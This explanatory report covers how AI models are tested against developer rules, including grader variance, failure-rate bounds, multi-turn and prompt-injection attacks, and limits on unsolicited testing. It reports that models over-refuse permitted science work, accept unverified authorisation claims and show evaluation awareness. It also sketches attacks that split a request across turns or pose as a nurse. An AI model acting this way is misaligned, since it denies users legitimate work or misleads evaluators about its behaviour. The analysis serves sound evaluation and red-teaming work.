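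Most of the 1,003 rules that Rhodes and Singer tested came from OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Only 25 came from an acceptable-use policy, which a financial industry group wrote. The results are therefore better evidence about model behaviour than about usage policies.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of 88 prompts testing the strictest rules in its own developer's document. Claude Sonnet failed 3 of 87 on the same document, and GPT-4o failed 58 of 160 on OpenAI's. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because OpenAI's document is harder to comply with. Both Claude models broke about 19 percent of OpenAI's strictest rules when Rhodes and Singer tested them.

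GPT-4o is also older than the version of the *Model Spec* it was tested on. The newest model in the study is GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since. On a smaller set of direct and adversarial prompts, GPT-5.5 violated 31.7 percent of OpenAI's strictest rules, compared with 41.5 percent for GPT-4o and 22 to 23 percent for the Claude models. The true rates are probably lower, because the extraction tended to drop qualifications from the rules, so a model can fail a prompt for doing something that the full text allows.

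Rhodes and Singer had three models from different companies grade the answers, and the results depended a good deal on the grader. Their main grader, a Claude model, gave GPT-4o a failure rate of 35 percent on OpenAI's strictest rules, while the other two gave it 22.5 and 42.5 percent. One model's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by as much as 0.22 between graders. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so a buyer can use such a test to compare two products, but any single figure is less reliable.

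### Developers' tests before release

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes "policy vulnerability testing", in which Anthropic has outside experts test its models in depth on topics from the usage policy. In 2024 the company explained how this worked for elections. Specialists first questioned the model by hand, as ordinary voters or people trying to misuse it might. Anthropic then turned the problems they found into automated tests with many more questions, and reran them after changing the model or its instructions to see whether the change had helped. Experts can spot wrong answers that no grader was looking for, and the automated tests then measure how common those answers are.

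Developers publish the results of their larger automated tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. It was also more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, which matters for any rule that depends on who is asking.

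The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A start-up that builds its own product on the model has to write its own instructions and can't assume that it will get the same results.

A small drop in these scores can mean a large relative increase in harmful responses. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model gave harmless responses to 97.84 percent of violating requests, 1.4 percentage points fewer than Claude Opus 4.6. The share of harmful responses therefore nearly tripled, from about 0.8 to 2.2 percent.

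OpenAI builds its main test from real conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests, so the gain in safety did not come from refusing more of everything. In a separate test, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

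A reader can't compare these results with Anthropic's, because the companies use different prompts, graders and definitions of a safe answer. OpenAI warns against comparing scores even between editions of its own cards. Its test also measures compliance with its "safety policies", which set out what the model may say and do, rather than with its usage policy for customers.

Google publishes less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports automated safety results as increases or decreases in percentage points. A 2-point improvement could mean the failure rate fell from 3 percent to 1 percent or from 40 percent to 38 percent. In 2025 Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who criticised Google for publishing the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and without key safety results.

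### How many clean trials are enough

A test that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. If a product fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the largest *p* at which a clean run would still happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

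For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the dose app fails on fewer than 0.1 percent of violating prompts, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the app fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 4,700 trials.

Few published tests are large enough to rule out low failure rates. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 300 harmful requests in Anthropic's election test, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 percent. A model that refused all 18 prompts in an AIR-Bench category might still fail about 15 percent of the time.

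The trials must also be independent, and they often aren't. Haiku's 88 clean prompts in BMMS give an upper bound of about 3.4 percent. But they test only 22 rules, with four prompts each, and a model that passes one prompt for a rule will probably pass the other three. If the four prompts for each rule always passed or failed together, there would be only 22 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 13 percent. Similarly, sending the woman's question to the app 3,000 times would show only that the app handles that one question well.

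Developers create another kind of dependence when they train a model on the prompts it failed and then repeat the test. The model may have learned the prompts instead of the rule. OpenAI reduces this problem in its jailbreak tests by having one AI attacker write half the prompts and keeping that attacker's work out of the training data.

Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the grader misses one violation in five, finding none in 3,000 trials gives the same bound as finding none in 2,400 perfectly graded trials, which is 0.125 percent.

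A low failure rate also offers less protection against repeated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections, which arrive in web pages or documents. At that rate, an agent facing 1,000 independent attacks would have a nearly 90 percent chance of failing to resist at least one.

### Long conversations, agents and real users

The 3/*n* bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Real patients sometimes spread a question over several messages. The woman might ask which strengths her tablet comes in, then what doctors usually prescribe when the first dose doesn't work, and finally, "So that would be two of mine?" The first two questions are harmless on their own, but if the app answers "yes" to the third, it has recommended a dose.

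Both Anthropic and OpenAI now test conversations of several turns. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier than previous models had. OpenAI uses automated attackers that adapt their approach to each answer, and in the strictest version of the test, one unsafe answer in any attempt fails the whole series. Testers can also have another model play an ordinary user, such as a patient, but simulated patients tend to be more articulate than real ones.

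Testers have to grade an agent's actions as well as its words. A health agent connected to an online pharmacy could order a stronger tablet without mentioning a dose, and a grader that read only the agent's final message would miss the violation. OpenAI's agent tests therefore check what the model did.

A test set usually has a different mix of requests than ordinary traffic does. OpenAI says the error rates in its main test do not represent average use, because it deliberately chose hard cases. If a tester quickly writes a set of polite questions, the error rate will probably be lower than in ordinary use. Measuring how often real patients receive an unreviewed dose would require grading a random sample of real conversations, which normally only the developer or the deployer has.

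Models can also behave differently if they detect a test, so the results may overstate how well they comply in ordinary use. OpenAI lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limitations of its alignment tests for Astra.

### Testing the product people use

Many of these results come from testing a model without the filters used in the finished product. OpenAI leaves the filters out of its main test to make sure the model itself behaves well. But a customer needs to know how the whole product behaves, which can be very different.

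*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of the version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic sold. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. It refused about 35 percent of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. It also labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. Anthropic's September system card says that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

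The most useful outside audits have tested finished products for a specific failure, as Reuters did when its reporters asked Grok to undress them in photos. An auditor could test the dose app this way by posing as a patient, but the test would only partly show whether the app complies with Anthropic's rule. If a new dose arrives two seconds after a question sent at three in the morning, almost certainly nobody reviewed it, but when the reply comes the next day, a doctor may have read it carefully, a clerk may have clicked "confirm", or the app may have delayed sending it.

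The auditor could check the review itself only by examining the deployer's records or planting cases with known errors, not by testing Claude alone.

### Testing without permission

Developers' own policies restrict who may run some of these tests. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, but allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits. It doesn't explain where benchmarking ends and safety testing begins. A researcher who sends ChatGPT the three dose questions and counts the answers seems to be doing both. The Reuters reporters arguably broke OpenAI's rule when they sent ChatGPT the same kind of request they had sent Grok, even though ChatGPT refused and the result was good publicity for OpenAI.

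Anthropic's narrower rule forbids intentionally bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaking, without prior authorisation. Asking the dose questions doesn't bypass any guardrails, so a researcher could probably do it without authorisation. The version with the false claim to be a nurse is less clearly allowed.

Rhodes and Singer left out 88 of the 489 rules that their panel had kept, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers' usage policies prohibit. They argue that models obey such rules most reliably, so leaving them out made the models look worse. That is plausible, but they couldn't check it without testing the excluded rules.

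Developers have also used their terms against critics. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and showed that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, OpenAI replied in a February 2024 court filing that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts" that violated the company's terms of use. The following month, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for independent testers, under which developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith or close their accounts. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

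Developers have a reasonable argument for some control, because a terrorist who wants instructions for a nerve agent can claim to be doing research. A developer that exempted everyone who made this claim would have no effective safeguard against such people.

Authorised testing solves part of this problem. Anthropic gives outside evaluators, including government institutes in Britain and the United States, access to its models. It also pays people who find flaws in its classifiers and gives some researchers free credits. OpenAI has a similar programme, which subsidised *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act.

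But the developer decides whom to authorise, and a journalist investigating the company may not want to ask its permission first. Testing some rules is also more dangerous than testing others. Developers have good reason to vet someone who wants to test the ban on chemical weapons, but much less reason to vet someone checking whether a chatbot will recommend a dose, claim to be a doctor or deny being an AI, since any customer can find that out by asking.
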